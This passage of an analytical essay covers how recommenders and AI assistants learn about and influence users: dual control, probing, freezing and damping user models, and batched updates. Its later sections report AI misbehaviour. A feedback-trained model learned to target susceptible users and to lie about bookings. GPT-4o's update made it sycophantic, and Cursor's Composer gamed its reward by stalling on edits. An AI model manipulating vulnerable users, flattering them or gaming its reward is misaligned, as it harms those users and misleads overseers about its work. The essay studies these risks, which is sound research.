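The controller learns about b from how the state responds to its actions. The response to a weak action is hard to distinguish from noise. Each action raises the precision of the estimate, 1/σ², by u² divided by the variance of the noise. The cautious action shrinks as uncertainty grows, so the controller learns least when its estimate is most uncertain. When the estimate's variance is 99, the action is −0.01, which lowers that variance by only about 1 per cent. Control engineers call this the *turn-off phenomenon*.

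The cautious controller can stop learning altogether if the effect it is estimating drifts. When the variance is 9, a cautious action reduces it by about 0.74. If drift adds 1 per round and the state stays near 1, the variance grows, the next action is weaker, and the controller gradually stops both acting and learning. Even without drift, if the estimated effect is exactly zero, neither the cautious nor the certainty-equivalent controller acts, so neither finds out whether the estimate is right.

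In engineering this is a serious failure. An autopilot that barely moves the rudder because the rudder's effect is uncertain will let the ship drift onto the rocks. When the system's actions influence a person, turning off may be the right outcome. The person's interests then develop without the system's push, and the people whose responses are most uncertain are influenced least. The platform loses whatever it hoped to gain by changing them, but they may never have wanted that change.

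This protection requires an action of zero to mean leaving the person alone. A recommender always shows something, so its designer would have to measure u as the departure from a baseline policy and choose a baseline that is itself acceptable. Turning off is also a disadvantage for people who want to change. Someone who installs an app to help them exercise more gets little help if it stops sending messages because their effect is uncertain.

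Caution may also be temporary. If the variance starts at 1, one cautious round reduces it to 0.8, and the action from the same state then grows from −0.5 to about −0.56. If the evidence keeps accumulating, the cautious controller eventually acts at nearly full strength. It delays strong influence until it can predict the effect, whether or not the effect is good for the person.

### When ignoring future learning costs nothing

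In some problems, a controller loses nothing by ignoring future learning. Bar-Shalom and Tse published the best-known result on this in 1974, for *linear-quadratic* problems, in which the state responds linearly to actions and the controller minimizes a quadratic function of states and actions. They argued that certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if actions have no effect on the variance of the estimation error, which measures how precisely the controller knows the state.

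A heating system nearly meets this condition, because the thermometer is equally accurate whether the heating is on or off. Klenske and Hennig's problem does not meet it, because a stronger push gives more information about b.

Derpich and Yüksel later showed that one direction of Bar-Shalom and Tse's argument is false. Certainty equivalence is optimal in these problems if actions do not affect uncertainty, but Derpich and Yüksel gave a counterexample in which it is optimal even though actions do affect uncertainty. They also proposed a weaker sufficient condition, which, according to Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026) in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, requires uncertainty to be independent of actions only within a restricted class of policies. *Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control*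 (2014) proves that certainty equivalence is optimal in another case of this kind, where an encoder sends measurements to the controller over a network.

The half of the theorem that still holds suggests a way to remove the reason to probe. Suppose the problem is linear-quadratic, and a platform knows how its feed changes people but learns about their current tastes only from a regular survey that is equally accurate whatever the feed contains. Then no choice of feed will make the next survey more informative, so the platform has no reason to probe. An ordinary recommender learns from reactions to what it shows, so its choices do affect how much it learns. A survey also won't remove the reason to probe if the platform doesn't know how its feed changes people, because a stronger push followed by a survey would reveal more about the effect.

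### What refusing to probe costs when actions determine what is observed

Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, calculate when a refusal to probe becomes expensive. Their main results concern a model with one state and one action:

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + noise
y_t = C u_t x_t + noise.

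This has the same form as the linear model of changing tastes, in which a rating depends on the product of the person's taste and the item. If the action is zero, the observation y_t is pure noise. The controller knows A, B and C but not the state, so a probe reveals what a person is like now, whereas in Klenske and Hennig's problem it reveals how they respond to influence.

The cost in each round is Qx² + Ru² + 2Sxu, with fixed weights Q, R and S. Maynard-Zhang and colleagues compare three policies with the best possible one:

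- The *open-loop* policy fixes all its actions in advance and ignores every observation.
- The certainty-equivalent policy multiplies its current estimate of the state by K, the factor that would be best if it could see the state.
- The probing policy usually does the same, but adds a fixed amount to its action if its estimate is close to zero, its uncertainty is close to the maximum and it has not probed recently. It stops probing near the end.

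The certainty-equivalent policy can stop learning here too. When its estimate is close to zero, its action is too, so the observation provides almost no information, and the estimate then shrinks further. If the estimate starts at exactly zero, it stays there, and the policy does no better than one that ignores observations.

Whether the policy escapes this trap depends on a measure of how much its own actions teach it,

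q = A²K²C²Σ̄² / σ_z²,

where Σ̄ is the variance of the state if nobody observes it and σ_z² is the variance of the noise in the observations. When the estimate is close to zero and uncertainty is near its maximum, the expected square of the estimate changes by a factor of about D² + q per round, where D = A + BK. If that factor is below 1, the estimate dies out, and the learning stops with it.

Maynard-Zhang and colleagues derive four thresholds:

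- q₁ = (1 − A²)(K²/Q)(R − S²/Q). Below this, even the best policy beats the open-loop policy by no more than a fixed amount, however long it runs.
- q₂ = (1 − A²)(1 − D²) / (2(1 − AD)). Above this, a suitable probing policy gains an advantage over the open-loop policy that grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, or faster.
- q₃ = 1 − D². Below this, the certainty-equivalent policy's advantage over the open-loop policy stays bounded.
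- q₄ = 2e^γ − D², or about 3.56 − D², where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Above this, the certainty-equivalent policy's advantage also grows in proportion to T, provided its first estimate and D are not zero.

When q lies between q₂ and q₃, a controller that refuses to probe therefore does worse than one that probes, by an amount that grows at least in proportion to the horizon. In that range, ordinary actions teach the controller too little to keep its learning going, but enough for an occasional probe to be worthwhile. In their simulations, Maynard-Zhang and colleagues set A to 0.8, S to 0 and the other parameters to 1, and varied the noise in the observations. The table gives the theoretical results for those settings.

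| Range of q | Best policy's advantage over open loop | Certainty-equivalent policy's advantage over open loop |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.08 | Bounded | Bounded |
| 0.08 to 0.22 | Not settled | Bounded |
| 0.22 to 0.89 | Grows with T | Bounded |
| 0.89 to 3.45 | Grows with T | Not settled |
| Above 3.45 | Grows with T | Grows with T |

The range from 0.22 to 0.89 corresponds to a noise variance between about 4.8 and 1.2. With more noise than that, the losses from probing eventually exceed the value of the information. The simulations fit this pattern. At q = 0.5, the probing policy's advantage grew steadily while the certainty-equivalent policy's stayed bounded. At q = 4, both grew. For large q, the two policies performed similarly, so refusing to probe reduced performance only slightly. A simulated system with three state variables behaved similarly, although the threshold formulas may not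 apply to it.

The proof splits the advantage over the open-loop policy into a benefit and a penalty in each round. The benefit is proportional to the reduction in uncertainty, and the penalty is proportional to the squared difference between the action and the certainty-equivalent one. A probe incurs the penalty once, but its benefit can last for several rounds because it moves the estimate away from zero, which makes the ordinary actions that follow larger and more informative. One probe can therefore lead to a series of stronger actions towards a person, none of which would count towards a cap on probes.

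Maynard-Zhang and colleagues do not apply their results to recommendation, though they cite work on platforms whose users' preferences evolve. Several of the model's assumptions would matter there. Like the linear model of tastes, the model excludes permanent changes. It also assumes that the controller already knows the dynamics, and the paper leaves learning them to future work. Losses are measured by the controller's own cost function, so a platform's loss from refusing to probe could grow while its users were better off.

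*Dual Control of Linear Systems from Bilinear Observations* (2026) provides simpler evidence for the value of probing. It tests a planner that predicts both the state and its own future uncertainty. In experiments, this planner could outperform controllers that separate estimation from control, and its actions differed most from theirs when uncertainty was high.

### Learning without planning to learn

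A designer can let a planner update its beliefs without giving it any reason to seek information by making it a passive planner. A passive planner keeps updating its posterior but plans the remaining rounds as if the posterior will never change again.

Keeping the posterior fixed during planning requires care when a system learns its policy from simulated people, as in the 2022 recommender study. If the recommender sees each simulated choice before it selects the next slate, training can reward an early slate for revealing information that improves later ones. To prevent this, the designer would have to evaluate plans whose later actions don't depend on simulated responses.

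In the ten-round example, the passive planner shows the immersive item only if it assigns malleability a probability above 37 per cent, because only then is showing the item in all ten rounds worth more than never showing it. A planner that accounts for future learning runs the trial at any probability above 5.6 per cent. Between those figures, restricting the system to passive planning prevents the trial and lowers the system's expected reward by up to about 1.1. Above 37 per cent, both planners show the item in the first round.

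Wang and colleagues identify the part of the planner's calculation that creates the incentive to explore. In their model, the system observes a single unknown parameter more precisely when it takes a larger action. They split the expected future cost into two parts. The first is the average cost if the system were about to learn the true parameter for certain, which doesn't depend on how much the current action reveals. The second is the remainder, which accounts for the entire incentive to explore. If a designer removes the remainder, the planner acts on its current estimate but still updates its beliefs after every observation.

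The planner then has no reason to give up reward for information, because its calculation assumes that full information will arrive anyway. In the ten-round example, if the calculation assumes that the next round will reveal who is malleable, it values showing the usual item first at 5.90 and the immersive item first at 5.88, so the planner shows the usual item. The information doesn't arrive, but the planner makes the same assumption in the next round and shows the usual item again.

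Approximating the future cost can unintentionally change a planner's incentive to learn. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the future cost is m² + λP, where m is the estimate and P is its variance. An observation reduces P and raises the expected value of m² by the same amount. At λ = 1 these effects cancel, so the planner has no incentive to learn. The planner takes larger actions to learn more when λ is above 1, and smaller actions to learn less when λ is below 1. The analysis covers one step of planning in a simple model, and Wang and colleagues leave open which complete problems have this property at every step.

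A designer can check for probes by calculating the best action twice, once with future updates included and once with the posterior held fixed inside the plan. If the best action is the immersive item in the first calculation and the usual one in the second, the value of learning accounts for the difference. With an approximate planner, some of the difference could come from approximation errors.

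Giving future learning no weight also removes a motive to move people into states that are easier to observe, where a system may learn more. In a numerical example of Corva's, observations get noisier as the state moves away from zero. Keeping the state at 0 yields about 0.55 *nats* of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 0.17 for moving it to 2. A recommender that valued information could try to keep people's tastes where it can read them most easily. A planner that gives future learning no weight may still do this if predictable people also bring in more reward, as they did in the 2022 simulations.

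## Freezing or damping the user model after release

A designer can go further than passive planning and restrict updates to the user model once people are using the system. *Freezing* stops these updates. *Damping* makes new data shift the posterior less than Bayes' rule would. A company can also keep the model fixed most of the time and release updates in batches.

### What there is to freeze

A user model usually contains two estimates, and a designer can freeze one without the other. The first describes the preference dynamics shared by all users. In the ten-round example, these are the share of people who are malleable and the payoffs that follow. The second describes one person's current state, such as whether this viewer is malleable, and the system updates it as it reads more of that person's history.

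Freezing only the dynamics doesn't prevent probes. A recommender whose estimate of the malleable share is fixed at 30 per cent can still run the trial on each person. To remove the reason for the trial, the designer must also freeze the estimate of the person's state, so that nothing a person does in round one affects the recommendation in round two. The recommender then has to commit to a plan in advance, and it chooses the usual item, as a passive planner would.

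That result depends on the estimate at the moment of freezing. If it is 40 per cent, showing the immersive item in all ten rounds is worth 0.4 × 8.4 + 0.6 × 3.0 = 5.16, which is more than the 5.0 from the usual item. The recommender therefore shows everyone the immersive item throughout, without running any experiment.

| What the system may update | Estimated share 30% | Estimated share 40% |
|---|---|---|
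| The person's state, with the dynamics frozen | One trial, then chooses (5.88) | One trial, then chooses (6.24) |
| Nothing | Usual item throughout (5.00) | Immersive item throughout (5.16) |

At 40 per cent, both systems change the same four people in ten. The fully frozen one is worse for the other six, because it keeps showing them an item worth 0.3 for nine more rounds after their first response shows that it doesn't suit them. If the true share is 30 per cent, the frozen system earns 4.62 per person instead of the expected 5.16. An engineer who reads the logs could notice the shortfall, but the system itself can't correct the mistake.

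The planner also has to take the freeze into account. Suppose an engineer blocks updates to the estimate, but the planner's calculations still assume them. With the estimate at 30 per cent, the planner shows the immersive item in round one to learn from the response. The estimate stays at 30 per cent, so if the planner treats each showing as the first, the trial looks worthwhile again in round two. The planner repeats the trial until only two rounds are left, running eight trials instead of one.

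### Fixed weights still allow learning

A language model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. Companies usually keep them fixed between releases, but an assistant can still update its user model from the conversation. Many assistants also store a profile or past conversations and add them to later requests.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how such a profile affects *sycophancy*, which they define as agreeing with a user when the situation calls for correction or resistance. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and sent them to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. The profile raised the rate of sycophancy by 6.97 percentage points on average. Every model's rate rose, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

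A profile of a different user had little effect, so the increase depended on the profile matching the user. Without a profile, past conversations in the voice of an invented user raised the rate by 1.7 to 2.6 points, while a long technical conversation lowered it slightly. A language model judged the replies and agreed with the majority of human judges on 92 per cent of 299 test cases. The study used no real users and did not measure whether anyone's preferences changed, but it shows that a model can treat people differently without a change to its weights.

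An operator could freeze the estimate of a person's state completely only by stopping replies from depending on anything the person had said earlier, which would make the assistant nearly useless. Deleting stored memory between conversations is more practical. This limits how much the system can accumulate about one person, though the system can still probe and use the answer within a single conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding profiles, or summarising them differently, when a task calls for factual correction. A designer worried about influence could also leave out anything that indicates how easily someone is persuaded.

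### Slower learning through damping

Damping keeps the user model up to date but makes it change more slowly. Suppose a system is estimating how strongly a type of item affects someone's interest. Before it sees any data, its probabilities for the effect follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each observation equals the true effect plus noise with variance 4. If the system gives every observation a weight w, its estimate after n observations with average ȳ is

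(wn/4) ȳ / (1 + wn/4),

and the variance of its posterior is 1/(1 + wn/4). Ordinary Bayesian updating has w = 1. The table assumes that the true effect is 1.

| Weight per observation | Observations | Expected estimate | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

At a weight of 0.1, the system needs 200 observations to match what full updating achieves with 20, but a few odd results have less influence. If the first observation were 10, full updating would move the estimate from 0 to 2, and damped updating would move it to 0.24.

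Damping can increase probing because it keeps the system uncertain for longer. Suppose a planner earns a bonus for information and runs a probe whenever it expects to gain more than 0.05 bits about the effect. The expected gain from one observation is ½ log₂(1 + variance/4), so it shrinks as the variance falls. The planner stops after ten probes with full updating, but after 100 if damping gives each observation a weight of 0.1.

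This calculation assumes that the planner values each probe as if it were going to update fully. If the planner accounts for the damping, it values the first probe at only 0.018 bits and never runs it. A planner that values information because it improves decisions is harder to predict. It learns less from each probe, so a single probe is less valuable, but it may run ten times as many if the answer is valuable enough. Damping is therefore safer with a planner that gives future learning no weight.

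Damping also has no effect on conclusive evidence. Giving an observation a weight of 0.1 means raising its probability under each hypothesis to the power 0.1. In the ten-round example, the first response to the immersive item has probability zero under one of the two hypotheses, and zero to the power 0.1 is still zero. A damped recommender would therefore learn from one trial as quickly as an undamped one and have the same reason to run it. Damping does reduce how much weaker evidence changes the estimate. A response nine times as likely from malleable people would raise the estimate from 30 to 79 per cent under Bayes' rule, but only to 35 per cent at a weight of 0.1.

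### When people drift and the model doesn't

People's preferences also change for reasons unrelated to the system, and a frozen estimate gradually becomes wrong. Suppose the system in the previous example learns from 20 observations with full updating and then freezes its estimate, with an expected squared error of 0.17. From then on, the true value drifts at random, with a variance of 0.01 per round. The expected squared error after t rounds is

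0.17 + 0.01t.

The frozen estimate's error grows without limit, reaching 1.17 after 100 rounds and 5.17 after 500. After about 83 rounds, the estimate is less accurate than the system's initial guess, made before it had any data. A system that keeps updating and allows for the drift has an error of about 0.20 however long it runs. If updates are damped by giving each observation a weight of 0.1, the error settles at about 0.34.

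If a system assumes preferences are fixed, its user model can effectively freeze without anyone intending it. Under ordinary Bayesian updating, each observation counts for less as the total grows. For example, after 1,000 observations, a new one might move the estimate by only about a thousandth of the difference between the predicted and observed values.

Someone who has given up drinking may keep seeing whisky advertisements because the frozen model still describes them as a drinker. If people drift towards what they see, as in Dean and Morgenstern's model of biased assimilation, the outdated recommendations may even pull them back towards their old preferences. A designer could reduce this problem by freezing what the system infers from behaviour while letting people correct their own profiles, although a person who has been influenced may also report the preference that resulted.

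### How few updates are enough

Companies often update in batches because retraining is expensive and engineers need time to check the result. Research on *batched bandits* shows that a system needs very few updates to learn well, so long intervals between releases may not limit what it can learn about influencing people.

Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, divide T rounds into M batches. During a batch, the algorithm can use results from earlier batches only. They prove that with K options, the lowest regret an algorithm can guarantee grows, up to logarithmic factors, as

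√K · T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))).

This holds when the company sets the batch lengths in advance, and choosing them during the run helps very little. The table gives the size of the T term for a million rounds.

| Batches M | Exponent of T | Regret, without constants, logarithms and √K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.571 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 0.533 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 0.516 | 1,250 |
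| No limit | 0.5 | 1,000 |

The number of batches needed to perform nearly as well as unlimited updating grows only as log log T, where T is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, this is about 4.3 with logarithms to base 2. In every batch but the last, the algorithm shows all remaining options equally often, then drops those that are clearly worse. In the last batch, it uses only the best remaining option. With four batches and a million rounds, it updates after roughly 1,600, 63,000 and 398,000 rounds. In simulations with three options and 50,000 rounds, four batches brought regret close to that of ordinary UCB.

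*Batched Thompson Sampling* (Kalkanlı and Özgür, 2021) shows that Thompson sampling also performs about as well with few updates as with many, even without knowing T in advance. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) finds that having few batches reduces performance more when the difficulty of the problem is unknown, but that this extra loss disappears once the number of batches exceeds the order of log log T. These limits apply to how often the policy changes, not to how much data is kept. As *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (2026) points out, most such algorithms may keep unlimited information between updates, so each release can draw on everything people did under the previous ones.

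An algorithm can also explore while its reward estimates stay fixed. *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* (Yu and Oh, 2026) separates updates that use rewards from updates that use only the situations the system has met and the actions it has taken. Over T rounds, its algorithms make on the order of log log T updates that use rewards. Between those updates, one of the algorithms tracks which combinations of features it has tried least and uses this to direct its exploration. A recommender that worked this way would keep its estimates of what people like frozen for long periods while deliberately choosing items to make the next update more informative.

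Batching can also replace the incentive to experiment on each person with an incentive to experiment on one group to learn about the next. Suppose the recommender in the ten-round example ignores each person's responses, but the company updates its estimate of the malleable share between releases. The share is equally likely to be 20 or 40 per cent. Showing the immersive item throughout yields an average reward of 4.08 per person if the share is 20 per cent and 5.16 if it is 40 per cent. Without further data, the usual item is better. But showing the immersive item to a first batch of 1,000 people loses only 380 in reward on average, and would almost certainly reveal the share. If a million people follow, this information adds an average of 0.08 per person, or 80,000 in total. A company that maximises reward would therefore run the experiment and, if the share turned out to be 40 per cent,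 push the preferences of the next million people.

These theorems assume fixed average rewards, so they don't establish how many updates a system needs when people change. Their practical lesson is that infrequent releases do little to limit learning. A better argument for infrequent releases is that someone can inspect each version before it reaches the public, which is feasible for four releases but not for a million updates.

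### Learning whom to target from feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a language model can learn harmful behaviour from a few batches of feedback. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model for its time, which its developer had trained to be safe. In each batch, the model talked to simulated users, who gave some replies a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down. Training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the new version talked to the next set of users.

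In one setting, users described a personal problem, such as the temptation to take drugs, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Williams and colleagues made some users susceptible, so that they rewarded replies encouraging the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background. It encouraged the harmful behaviour in those users and gave the others appropriate advice. The model targeted susceptible users even when they were not described as gullible.

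These conversations lasted one turn, so the model could not probe anyone and then act on the result. It had already learned during training which details went with which ratings. Freezing the weights after training would have preserved this behaviour, because the model needed only to read the description of each new user.

Two attempted remedies had limited success. Mixing in safety data did not help much, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in a booking task the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to steer people away from booking at all. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the harmful behaviour.

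The study's main weakness is that the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so it doesn't show how often real people would do so. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) provides evidence from real users of Meta's assistant. Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji, and used it to train the assistant, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 on the predicted hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent, and a weight of 0.3 by 28 per cent.

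Users give hearts to about 0.1 per cent of messages, so the larger increase amounts to roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages. The assistant's tone became more effusive, and under heavy optimisation it began to end replies with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Its scores for helpfulness and safety also fell. Helpfulness fell less at the lower weight on user feedback, but safety fell by a similar amount at both weights. Han and colleagues do not report whether the assistant treated susceptible people differently or whether anyone's preferences changed.

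### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had released five major updates to the model in about a year, or one every ten weeks on average. Between releases, the weights stayed the same for everyone.

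The update of 24 and 25 April made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It also found that users' stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that they did so generally.

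Ratings don't always reward flattery. In three collections of human judgements that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one only slightly more often than the rejected reply was. The difference ranged from 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and ties were the most common result. People made those judgements by comparing replies, mostly for research, and ChatGPT users rating a conversation about their own lives may behave differently. Even a slight tendency could matter if training optimises for it strongly enough.

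Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, and their ratings and usage were favourable, though it published no figures for the gain. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like it. Relying on ratings like Bob's is difficult in a real product because a test that counts approval can't distinguish a reply that serves people from one that makes them easier to please. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time".

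Releasing updates in batches let OpenAI restore the earlier version quickly, but it also meant that hundreds of millions of people received the faulty one within two days. The rollback could not undo any changes in those users. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it might let volunteers try some updates first.

### Cursor's updates every few hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, does the opposite and retrains its Tab model on users' responses several times a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how Tab suggests the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

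A simplified version of the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 25 per cent. The trained model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all of the gain came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

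Cursor updates its model so often because it trains with a *policy gradient* algorithm, which varies the model's suggestions at random and then makes the variations that earned more reward more likely. The algorithm's calculation is valid only for data from the version being trained, so each update makes earlier data stale. A long freeze would leave Cursor with much less usable data. The random variation also means that programmers see some suggestions whose main value is as training data. These probes are mild because a bad suggestion distracts a programmer only for a moment and the algorithm doesn't select people who seem easy to influence.

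In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor had extended the method to Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. The company can release a new version every five hours, after automatically testing it for serious regressions. It trains on real users partly because simulated ones would introduce modelling errors, the problem that limited the 2022 recommender study.

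| Product | Time between updates | Signal from users | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | About ten weeks on average | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, among other rewards | Favourable user tests, then a rollback |
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | Suggestions accepted or rejected | 21% fewer suggestions, 28% higher acceptance rate |
| Cursor Composer | As little as five hours | Responses to the model's work | Edits kept up 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups down 3.13%, delay down 10.3% |

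Composer also learned to exploit its reward. It received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it started asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. The share of replies containing edits fell until engineers noticed and changed the reward. Frequent updates let the company remove such a habit as quickly as it develops. The engineers could notice this one because a fall in edits is easy to measure. A gradual change in what programmers want from the editor, or in how carefully they read its suggestions before accepting them, might look like an improvement on all the measures that Cursor reports.

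Neither OpenAI nor Cursor is known to model preference dynamics explicitly in these products. Tab has no separate estimate of the probability that a programmer will accept a suggestion, although Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain presume that the network represents it internally. A network trained on people's responses could likewise represent internally how their preferences change. Engineers would then have no separate estimate of the dynamics to freeze or damp, and could only restrict the training of the whole model.
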